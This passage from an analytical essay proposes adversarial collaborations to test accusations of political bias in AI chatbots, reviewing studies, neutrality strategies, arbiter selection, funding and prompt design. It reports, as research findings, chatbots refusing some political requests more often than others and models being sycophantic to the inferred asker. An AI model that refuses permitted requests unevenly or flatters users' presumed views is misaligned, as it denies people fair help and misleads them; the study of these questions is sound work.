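The result can also change with the kind of issue. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked several older models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. In the Netherlands, the models were near the center-left parties on economic questions, but well to the traditional side of them on social and cultural questions, near the Christian Democrats. In Norway the models were close to the core of the left, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the center. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with German parties and found a left lean that was stronger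 in larger models and varied with the language of the questions.

A testable claim about political lean has to specify the model, the country, the language, the kind of issue, and the people or parties the model is compared with. If the two sides can't agree on the comparison, they can each choose one and report both results.

### Unequal treatment and one-sided errors

Testing for even-handedness avoids some of this trouble because the camps don't have to agree on where the political center is. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legal scenarios about international conflicts in which only the country names differed. The models' arguments often differed even when the countries were fictional or not in any dispute. So a difference between two answers doesn't by itself show political bias. Testers also need to know how much answers vary when nothing political has changed.

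The accuser and the skeptic also need to agree on which requests mirror each other. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes how GPT handled questions that contained false claims about German parties. It was especially likely to reject claims about the far-right AfD, even when it had little knowledge of the subject. When its knowledge was firm, it corrected the false claim in 57% of cases for the AfD and 52% for Die Linke, a far-left party. The accuser would compare the AfD with the mainstream parties, while the skeptic would compare it with Die Linke.

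Factual errors look easier to judge because there is a right answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected findings from leading economics and finance journals about whether one thing increases or reduces another. They used four language models to pick out cases, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring, where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Twenty models then predicted the result in 878 such cases. On average they were right 70.3% of the time when the published finding matched the interventionist view and 59.8% when it matched the market view. The gap was 20 points in health care and 1 point in trade. Two Claude models had a small gap in the other direction.

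Skeptics can reasonably reply that what looks like left-wing bias may come from guessing based on how such studies usually turn out, rather than from ideology. The published findings matched the interventionist view in 57.7% of cases. A model that had the right answer for 30% of cases and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, would be right in about 70% of the interventionist cases and 60% of the market cases. That is almost exactly what the researchers found. Lee and colleagues checked whether the market cases were harder, and the gap barely shrank when they matched cases for difficulty. But matching for difficulty would not remove a gap caused by this kind of guessing.

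The direction of the errors is a better test because the imaginary model's mistakes would favor each side equally often. Lee and colleagues subtracted the number of errors favoring the market view from the number favoring intervention, then divided the difference by the total number of errors. The result averaged 2.3% for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and 7.3% for open ones, which anyone can download. The models may be biased, but much less than the 10-point gap suggests. Someone who thinks academic economists lean left could also reject the journals as a source of right answers, so the camps must agree on that source first.

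### Intent and influence need other evidence

A model can lean politically without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found mostly left-leaning material in the political text used to train models, which could produce a left lean by itself. The evidence of intent is better for Grok. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish study, told Chalmers University of Technology that Musk has said he wants the model to be more in line with his own views. Johansson also said that more of those values appear in its texts.

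A company's instructions to the people who rate its model's answers would help test claims about intent, as would versions of the model from before and after a disputed change. If the lean was already there before the change, the change did not cause it. Without such evidence, the camps should leave intent out of their study and say so.

To find out whether a model changes people's opinions, researchers need to assign people at random to use it or not. A 2026 study whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* found that people who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their attitudes toward its position. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them did not prevent the shift. The study shows what a biased assistant can do, but not how biased ordinary chat services are.

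Perceived slant is also a poor guide to a model's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is partisan. A model with an obvious slant might therefore change fewer opinions than one whose slant nobody notices.

### When the experts agree with one party

Some disagreements about bias are about values. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry and viewpoint diversity in universities, warns in its guide *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) that the method probably works less well when people mainly disagree about what to value or what counts as evidence. It may still help if they can extract some empirical claims from the dispute. For example, a study can establish whether a model's answers on abortion are closer to those of Democratic voters than to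 those of Republican voters, but not whether they should be halfway between the two.

Facts and values are hardest to separate when expert evidence favors one party's position. Nearly all climate scientists think human activity is warming the planet, and most economists think tariffs raise prices for buyers in the country that imposes them. The first view is unwelcome to many US Republicans, and the second to a Republican administration that likes tariffs. A model that reports both accurately will be closer to Democratic voters on these questions. Its makers could put it halfway between the parties only by training it to express doubts that the evidence does not support. If neutrality means equal distance from the parties, it conflicts with truth-seeking, yet the executive order on federal AI purchases calls for both.

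*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that models trained to be honest and harmless are bound to lean left. It argues that honest models accept the scientific consensus, which is closer to liberal positions on some subjects, and cites research in which training for truthfulness increased the left lean. Models trained to be harmless also give great weight to preventing harm and treating people fairly, while conservatives tend to put more weight than liberals on community, authority and sacredness.

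Skeptics can fairly say that an accurate answer about the climate is not biased. But a model that ranks fairness above authority reflects a choice about values, and an accuser can reasonably object to that choice. Accuracy also doesn't explain every political lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models, which score answers during training, gave left-leaning statements higher scores than right-leaning ones, before any extra training for truthfulness.

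I would not call a model biased for reporting expert evidence that helps one party if it just as readily reports evidence that helps the other.

 

An accuser can accept that tariffs raise prices and still ask whether the model is equally blunt when experts contradict the left. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* counts popular beliefs about rent control and the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves as economic misconceptions. A model that firmly corrected the belief about tax cuts but hedged about rent control would be biased, even if every sentence it wrote were true. If it corrected both equally firmly, that would count against the accusation.

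Reporting evidence is also different from recommending a policy. The LLM judges in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) flag "normative bias" when an answer makes moral judgments or recommendations that go beyond the evidence, and they separately flag loaded framing and leaving out one side's facts. By this standard, a model may say that tariffs raise prices but should not conclude that Congress ought to repeal them, because someone can accept that tariffs raise prices and still think protecting domestic steelmakers is worth it.

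Before the test, the camps can sort their questions into those with an agreed factual answer, which they score for accuracy, and those about policy, which they score for even-handedness. If they dispute whether experts agree on a question, they can report its results separately so that neither camp can use it to decide the verdict.

### Why perfect neutrality is impossible and what can replace it

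*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, argues that no model can be completely neutral. The political center is itself a position, and saying nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden. Training is also a technical obstacle, because people with their own biases produce the data and rate the answers.

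But neutrality can be a matter of degree, and the researchers propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It withholds useful information, and refusing only one side is itself biased |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused, or take a stated fact as an endorsement |
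| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what people already believe |
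| System transparency | The company documents the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse them, and some models may spread misinformation |

Some of these approximations are incompatible. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly toward the user's own party when its memory was on. A company aiming for reflective neutrality could call this a small success, even though it is a small failure of uniform neutrality. Reflective neutrality is also hard to reconcile with truth-seeking on factual questions. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) interprets the executive order's truth-seeking principle to mean that factual answers should stay the same whoever asks. The camps need to say which approximation they are testing, because they may both demand neutrality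 but mean opposite things by it.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models used. On questions about political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the work, says that open-source models were more biased overall. However, the researchers chose the desired response to each kind of question, and GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. When two people checked a small sample, agreement was 75%. An accuser could reasonably ask for a different judge.

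The impossibility argument does not excuse companies for a large bias. If neutrality comes in degrees, testers can measure how far a model falls short. The argument does weaken accusations that rest on a single screenshot, because even a model that is balanced on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

### Using language models to find the disagreement

Extracting testable claims from years of argument is slow, and language models may be able to help. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried this in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, using a dispute about how people judge crowds. People who see a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. One camp thought the overestimate was larger when that group was also a minority in the viewer's own community. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected in *No evidence for social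 factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that this conclusion rested on a single experiment, in which white Americans estimated the proportions of Black and white faces.

The collaborators, who included Clark and Tetlock, used language models to extract each camp's propositions, identify the main disagreements and suggest experiments. People then refined the designs into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. Varying both lets researchers separate the effect of the faces themselves from the effect of the group's social position, which is hard to do with participants from only one community.

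People generally overestimated the minority share, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their community. Gayet and his colleagues had doubted this second effect. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. This is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations have had, but no comparison group worked without AI, so the convergence may have come from clear results or ordinary joint work rather than from the AI.

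The collaborators suggest that an AI tool can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That will be harder when the dispute is about whether AI is impartial, because someone who accuses ChatGPT of bias is unlikely to let it summarize their case. The two sides could use models from rival companies and require each side to approve the summary of its own position.

### A worked example

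Suppose an accuser says: "This chatbot is left-wing. It writes whatever Democrats ask for and lectures Republicans." Most of this is a complaint about unequal treatment, so the camps could rewrite it as follows:

> When users ask this version of the chatbot for a persuasive article on a contested policy, it gives full help less often for articles on the Republican side than for mirrored articles on the Democratic side. The difference is at least 5 percentage points.

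"Full help" means that the chatbot argues the requested side throughout, without refusing or adding unrequested counterarguments. The camps choose 400 pairs of requests that both consider fair. They treat 5 points as the smallest difference that matters, and both will call the model unbiased on this measure if the difference is smaller. Both numbers are only illustrations.

In the Swedish study, GPT followed instructions to argue against a proposal 98% of the time, but followed instructions to argue for one only 83% of the time. If most of the Republican articles opposed a proposal, the chatbot could seem to favor Republicans because it follows negative instructions more reliably. So the Republican article should support the proposal in half of the pairs and oppose it in the other half.

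Before the run, each camp signs a statement about every possible outcome:

| Outcome | Accusers' commitment | Skeptics' commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Republican articles get full help less often, by 5 points or more | "We will claim unequal treatment on this task only." | "We accept that the chatbot disadvantages Republicans on this task." |
| The difference is under 5 points in either direction | "We withdraw the accusation for this task and version." | "We will call the chatbot even-handed on this task only." |
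| Democratic articles get full help less often, by 5 points or more | "We withdraw the accusation and will report the opposite bias." | "We accept that the chatbot disadvantages Democrats on this task." |
| The estimate is too uncertain to tell | "We will not claim support for our view." | "We will not claim that the chatbot passed." |

The camps should also write down any objections they already have while they can still change the design. A skeptic might think that only the chat app counts, or an accuser might think that articles are the wrong thing to test.

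## Choosing the participants, the arbiter and the terms

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have completed or announced an adversarial collaboration on AI political bias, though a few projects have some features of one.

The closest work to an adversarial collaboration on AI political bias is by Philip Tetlock and David Rozado, a New Zealand academic who has published on the political biases of language models since 2023. Their proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, won funding from ACX Grants, a private program. They ran "turnabout tests" on thirty models, in which each model judged matched evidence with the political cues reversed. When the models judged material such as mathematical proofs and CVs, they favored left-leaning people modestly, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence was itself political,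 such as data on whether a policy had worked, the bias to the left was larger and did not shrink comparably in more capable models. The proposal names no researcher who expected a different result, so no skeptic helped decide which cases counted as matched.

In *Proposal* (August 2026), jroehl, a member of the conservative forum Free Republic, suggested that a committee of users put the same ten or twelve questions to every major chatbot. jroehl wanted to settle the questions before anyone saw the answers and was willing to find that the group's assumptions were wrong, but the arbiter would have been one of the forum's own moderators. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that three outside groups are helping to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, but the company chose those groups itself.

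### Who can speak for each camp

Advocacy groups reach the people whom a joint study most needs to convince, but they are used to work that requires less evidence. Ruiz (2026), in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, faulted Claude for not saying whether it was dirtier for a Democrat to endorse a Republican or for Democrats to recruit, as they reportedly did, a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. An article can rest on one question like that, but a study would need more. Some skeptics would be just as hard to recruit. Molloy calls the accusation of liberal bias a "con", and someone who thinks the other side is lying has little reason to design a test with them.

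Academics with published findings are easier to hold to a position because anyone can look up what they have claimed. It is also a good sign if a candidate has published something awkward for their own side, as Rozado did with his finding about proofs and CVs, which weakens part of the accusation. But a reader of the Media Research Center's articles may never have heard of Rozado, and won't feel bound by what he signs.

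If the leading figures refuse, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people on the edge of their circle. These people may be more flexible, but they may also concede points that a committed accuser would contest.

The best arrangement is probably for advocacy groups to nominate academics to do the work and endorse them publicly before the run. Some people will still decline to take part, some of them in good faith. In the exchange with Clark and Ferguson, Lee Jussim strongly disagreed with Kahneman's low opinion of published criticism and said the best way to correct the record is to attempt to correct it. A critic who shares this view could publish objections to the plan before the run instead of joining.

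Including both ChatGPT and Grok would help keep the standards fair, because whatever someone demands of one model will also apply to the other.

Choosing participants from two camps will leave some people out, however. One of Isch and colleagues' respondents disliked the method's suggestion that an argument has "two (and only two)" sides. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how often models refused to write flyers and poems critical of different governments. The Board warns that models may be spreading some governments' restrictions on speech to users elsewhere. A panel of American Democrats and Republicans might never think to test this, and might not notice that the answers they were arguing about look centrist in Sweden.

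A third camp would bring in such views but also add another veto. It is simpler to limit the claim to US politics and say so in the title. The camps could also let outsiders write a small share of the prompts and report those results separately.

### Finding an arbiter

Clark and Tetlock's Adversarial Collaboration Project is the obvious place to look for an arbiter, but a skeptic could fairly object to Tetlock, and perhaps to his close colleagues, because he is also Rozado's partner in the bias audit. The project, which had brought together dozens of academics by 2023, according to Times Higher Education, could still advise while someone else arbitrates.

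Qualified people with no ties are hard to find. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has studied how Democrats and Republicans perceive slant in models' answers. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that AI companies should not grade themselves, and discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto on unrelated matters. He also advises Forum AI, which published *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* and builds political evaluations with a bipartisan group of experts. Ties like these need not disqualify anyone if both camps know about them and still accept that person. If the ties come out after the results, the losing camp will use them to reject the study.

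The camps could choose an arbiter by adapting the definition in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). It defines an answer on a controversial topic as neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side approves. Each camp could propose five candidates and privately score all ten from 0 to 10. The candidate whose lower score is highest would become the arbiter, so someone with two 7s would beat someone with a 10 and a 4.

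A camp could cheat by giving every candidate from the other list a zero. If no candidate gets at least a 6 from both camps, each camp can appoint one arbiter, and those two can choose a third to break ties.

### What AI companies should be allowed to do

The camps need data and control that only the companies have. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, outside researchers cannot see what people ask chatbots, so they do not know which prompts would reveal anything about real effects. Companies also control the system prompt, can replace a model halfway through a study and decide how it searches the web. Search could matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny reports that in Convovo's test of voting advice, Grok's search results included posts or pages from X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

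A company could join as a skeptic. It would then find an unwelcome result hard to dismiss, but it would also get a veto over the questions. Its staff might need lawyers' permission before conceding anything that could affect federal contracts.

The opposite option is to keep companies out entirely. *Poli-Bias* tested only downloadable models, to fix the exact version of each. This does not work for ChatGPT or Claude. Testers can use ordinary accounts for those, but the company can then say that the settings were wrong, as OpenAI did about Convovo's test.

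It seems best to treat the company as a supplier. Before the run, it would state in writing which version and settings represent what users see, and promise to keep them unchanged until an agreed date. It could give the arbiter summaries of what people ask, but it would not see the prompts in advance or help choose the participants. If it refused to specify the settings, the camps would choose them and publish the refusal. The arbiter could give the model the same few prompts at the beginning and end of the run, because a large shift in the answers would suggest the model had changed.

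Companies sometimes prefer to hire an accuser. Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, reports that Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Under the settlement, he became Meta's adviser on AI bias. He declined to say whether Meta had paid him, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*. Starbuck may well get Meta to fix real problems, but if he later calls its models fair, outsiders will not know whether the models improved or the settlement changed what he was willing to say.

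### Who pays

Rozado and Tetlock asked for $50,000 to do half of their planned measurements and $150,000 to do all of them and try some remedies. A joint study would probably cost more than $50,000, since its budget would also have to cover an arbiter and perhaps hundreds of human readers.

The National Science Foundation and the Adversarial Collaboration Project paid for the rigidity study by Bowes and colleagues. Government money would make a study independent of AI companies, but skeptics may not trust a grant from the current administration. Accusers would distrust money from OpenAI or Google even more. The camps could split the cost, but an advocacy group cannot match a large company's budget.

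Private foundations are the remaining option for funding. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked chatbots on free expression with support from the Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation. It names both foundations on its site.

Naming the funders does not end the argument. The Future of Free Speech is also one of the three groups in Anthropic's review, which Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, attacked because of money from left-leaning donors. His criticism extended to the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, though he noted that it also receives large grants from conservative foundations. Its president replied that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. Lucas did not identify any mistake in the groups' work, and one of them had produced evidence for his side: in 2024, The Future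 of Free Speech found that chatbots refused right-of-center requests more often than left-of-center ones.

Lucas made a stronger point about the third group, the Collective Intelligence Project, when he reported that two of its donors, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, had bought shares in Anthropic. A donor who owns shares has a direct financial interest in the result of a review, whereas a donor's politics may or may not influence it.

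A joint study should take money from several foundations with different politics, and from none that holds shares in a company the study tests. The foundations should pay the full amount to the arbiter's university before testing starts, so that none of them can stop the study if the results look bad.

### The written agreement

Some of Isch and colleagues' respondents recommended an agreement that works "almost as a contract". An agreement for a study of AI bias could read as follows, though the deadlines and word limits are only suggestions.

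| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Publication | "We will publish within 90 days of the last model answer, whatever the result. If we cannot agree on a text, the arbiter will publish the data and the planned analysis." |
| Separate statements | "Each camp may add up to 1,000 words of its own. The other camp may reply but may not edit them." |
| Deadlock | "If we disagree about the design for more than 14 days, each camp will submit a final proposal and the arbiter will choose one without changing it." |
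| Withdrawal | "Either camp may leave before the run. If a camp leaves later, the study will continue, its earlier approvals will stand and the paper will print its reasons." |
| Data | "Only the arbiter will hold the answers until the planned analysis is finished. We will then release all of them, with dates, versions and settings." |
| Public comment | "We may discuss the plan in public at any time, but not the results before release." |
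| Disclosure | "Before the run, every participant, arbiter and funder will publish any income from or shares in AI companies and any paid political work. Participants and arbiters will also describe their political views." |

The deadlock clause makes the arbiter choose between two complete proposals to discourage extreme ones. If the arbiter could split the difference, each camp would gain by asking for more than it wanted. When the arbiter must accept one proposal whole, an unreasonable camp is likely to lose. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes a different rule for the company's own evaluations, in which the hardest judgments go to its bipartisan experts and its leadership team. That may make sense for a company, but in a joint study neither camp should have to accept a ruling from someone with a product to sell.

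Under the draft, a camp can leave in the middle of the run but cannot withdraw its approval of the questions. Without this restriction, a camp could leave to suppress an unfavorable result.

The data clause needs a technical safeguard, because the losing camp may suspect that someone deleted answers. The *Poli-Bias* researchers stored every response in records that allow additions but no changes, along with digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file does. If the arbiter publishes the codes on the day of the run, anyone can later check that the released answers are the originals.

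The ban on public comment covers only the study's results. It doesn't require an advocacy group to stop criticizing ChatGPT for months, which no such group would agree to.

### How it can go wrong

An opponent may turn out to be too mild, rejecting hardly any questions or predicting nearly the same result as the other camp. The arbiter should therefore ask each candidate for a private numerical prediction before appointing anyone. In the worked example above, the camps treat a gap under 5 percentage points as unbiased, so a candidate who expects a gap of 1 point should not represent the accusers, and the arbiter should find someone who expects a larger one.

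A camp may also disown its representative. The first sign will probably be articles that discuss the representative's donors or friends and say little about the study, as happened to the Foundation for American Innovation. Participants should publish their disclosures at least a month before the run and ask the advocacy groups to either endorse them as representatives or name replacements by a fixed date. A group that knew about a donor and didn't object will find it harder to complain later. If no group on one side will endorse anybody, the paper should describe its result as an agreement among academics.

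Some advocates benefit more from the dispute than they would from settling it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that calling a model partisan makes it less persuasive. Someone who wants the public to distrust ChatGPT can therefore do a lot by repeating the accusation, and a joint study might leave them unable to keep making it. A company may likewise prefer an endless dispute to an agreed finding against it.

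Some potential participants won't name any result that would change what they say in public. The opposing camps should accept only participants who sign a statement of what they would say publicly after each possible outcome, and let everyone else submit questions. If a prominent critic or company refuses to sign, the paper can report that they were invited and refused.

Deliberate delay is harder to recognize, because careful work also takes time. It becomes suspicious when a camp reopens questions it has already settled or keeps asking to wait for the next model. The agreement should set the date of the run first, then set a deadline for each step before it. If a camp misses a deadline without a good reason, the arbiter should adopt the other camp's draft.

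The camps could agree to rerun the study on each major new version under the same terms, with fresh prompts, which would at least make it less tempting to wait for the next model. Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argues that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls for independent platforms to monitor political bias.

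## Choosing the questions, the instructions and the apparent user

After signing the agreement, the camps have to decide what to ask the model, which instructions to add, and what kind of user the prompts should appear to come from. Each decision can change the result a great deal. In a dispute from the summer of 2026, for example, a newspaper and one of its critics tested the same two models and got very different numbers.

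### The Washington Post's test and a re-run

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) described a Washington Post test of six models. The Post took 30 questions from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and sent them through the API, with personalization off. In the system prompt, it instructed the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt, and not "give the essay a title". A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

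GPT-5.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and gave only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Headlines such as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* left out the conditions of the test.

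OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. A blogger who also thought the test unfair then repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger's results under the Post's instructions were close to the Post's, so OpenAI probably used different settings. The blogger then removed the word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally the questions that had a fringe option.

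| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Re-run with the Post's instructions | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Language models scored the answers in the re-run, but their labels matched the Post's in 178 of 180 cases, so the scoring does not explain the drop.

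To remove the fringe questions, the blogger kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One question that failed this test asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions passed, and that GPT-5.5, without a system prompt, argued only the left-leaning side in about 65% of its answers to the other 11. So most of the one-sidedness that remained at that stage came from questions where one option had little support even in its own party.

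This is a serious criticism of the Post's 80% figure, but the word limit is easier to defend than the blogger acknowledges. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so thirty words are enough for a balanced answer. The limit also shows which argument a model leaves out when space is short.

The blogger also chose the new conditions after seeing the Post's result, and every change was likely to make the models look more balanced. An accuser repeating the test might instead have told the models to pick a side. When Convovo did that with a later OpenAI model, the model chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate.

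To the blogger's credit, the re-run included a stricter scoring that favored the accusers. It counted an answer as slanted if it mentioned both sides but preferred the left's arguments or didn't seriously consider the right's arguments. Even without the system prompt and the fringe questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed some leftward preference. The share of the same GPT-5.5 answers counted as slanted is therefore 15.8% or 72.6%, depending on whether a passing mention of the other side is enough for an answer to count as not slanted.

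The blogger removed the conditions in a fixed order, so the table cannot show how much each one matters by itself. Dropping the fringe questions while keeping the word limit might have reduced the 80% a lot or hardly at all. Some of the instructions may also have had unintended effects. When the blogger tried them separately, the instruction not to give the essay a title appeared to matter more than the one about grade level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" might explain the difference, because it suggests a text that argues for one side.

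Neither set of numbers applies to the models people use now. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and both companies have updated their models again since. Anyone who wants to cite the 80% or the 15.8% against a current model would have to rerun the test.

### What the two sides could have settled first

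If the Post and its critic had planned one test together, they would have had to discuss at least five choices before seeing any answers.

| Choice | The Post | The re-run | A possible joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 30 words | No limit | Run both, and find out how often users ask for short answers |
| Other instructions | Four more sentences in the system prompt | None | Add the sentences one at a time |
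| Fringe options | Kept | Dropped after the Post's result was public | Set the threshold first, and include fringe options from both sides |
| Wording | From the earlier study | The same | Let each camp flag loaded questions before the run |
| Headline measure | Share of answers with only one side's arguments | The same, plus stricter scores | Choose one headline measure and report the others below it |

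A rule that drops fringe options loses some information. Perhaps a model should argue only against conquest, but the camps would also want to know whether it argues just as firmly against an equally unpopular idea from the left. They could pair the conquest question with one about, say, abolishing private property, and use polls to check that the two proposals are about equally unpopular, each within the party it supposedly comes from.

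One loaded question is "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" Many conservatives want elected officials to have some say over public universities but would not say they oppose academic freedom. If a model defends academic freedom, the Post's method counts that as a left-leaning argument, even though the question's wording already makes that side sound more attractive. A conservative involved in the planning would probably have caught this.

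The camps would also have had to discuss the difference between the model and the ChatGPT app. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that removing the system prompt does not reproduce ChatGPT, because the app adds OpenAI's own instructions and gives the model other tools. The last two rows of the re-run may be closer to ordinary use than the Post's figures, but neither side tested what a ChatGPT user sees.

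### Questionnaires and templates

Questionnaires restrict the model even more than a word limit does, by making it choose from a few fixed answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight downloadable models in 300 configurations. These varied the language (14 were used), the introduction, the wording of the instructions, and the labels and order of the answers. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the result shifted with the instructions, the language, the answer labels and whether a model could explain itself before choosing. A single run could therefore place the same model noticeably differently depending on the wording.

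The order of the answers can produce a political score that has nothing to do with the questions. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first answer, "Strongly Disagree", would land 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis, which runs from −10 to +10. To correct for this, they asked every question with the answers and their labels in normal and reversed order, then averaged the results so that such habits cancel out. But the correction also puts a model whose answers don't depend on the questions exactly at the center, where it looks moderate. The smallest model in the study got the score the researchers would expect from such a model. Anyone who wants to call a model centrist should first check that its answers change when the statements do.

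Many researchers have moved from questionnaires to realistic requests, which they produce in large numbers with templates. In IssueBench, for instance, the X in a template such as "Write an essay about X" can be any issue. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such prompts with real ones from public chat logs and with ones Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing real examples. Three people ranked sets of three prompts, one of each kind, by how likely a real person would be to type them. They put the real prompt first 39% of the time, the model-written one 36% and the templated one 25%.

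Chalkidis then gave the templated and model-written prompts to GPT 5.4 mini and scored each answer on a scale from −2 for one side of the issue to +2 for the other. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, answers to the templated ones were on average 0.48 points from the middle, and answers to the model-written ones 0.07. For requests for information about climate change, the distances were 1.63 and 0.39 points, both toward urgency.

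The templates seem to cause much of this. A phrase that has to fit dozens of sentences tends to be stiff and to take something for granted. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response", for example, implies that a policy response is needed. A study that uses such phrases may be measuring how a model reacts to a leading question. Skeptics therefore have reason to doubt some of the lean that earlier template studies found, although Chalkidis covered only six topics and reported similar patterns for just one other model, Grok 4.3.

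Using only real prompts would avoid the problem, but there are too few of them. On immigration, Chalkidis found 44 real prompts from one side of the debate that asked for the model's opinion, 10 from the other side, and hardly any requests for help with writing. The recent conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel had only four prompts in total, because the logs are older than the conflict.

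*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a workable compromise. The researchers took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts and edited them lightly, for example by turning a statement into a question. Each issue has two prompts at each of five levels, from strongly in favor to strongly against. Reddit users are hardly typical of the public, but a joint study could collect posts the same way from forums that each camp considers representative of its own side. Model-written prompts could fill the gaps if both camps approved every one.

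### Who the model thinks is asking

The inferred asker is the kind of person a model takes its user to be. A model may infer one even from a prompt that gives no information about the user. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same questions, changing only a sentence about the asker, and collected 30,990 responses. "Sycophancy" here means telling users what they seem to want to hear. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

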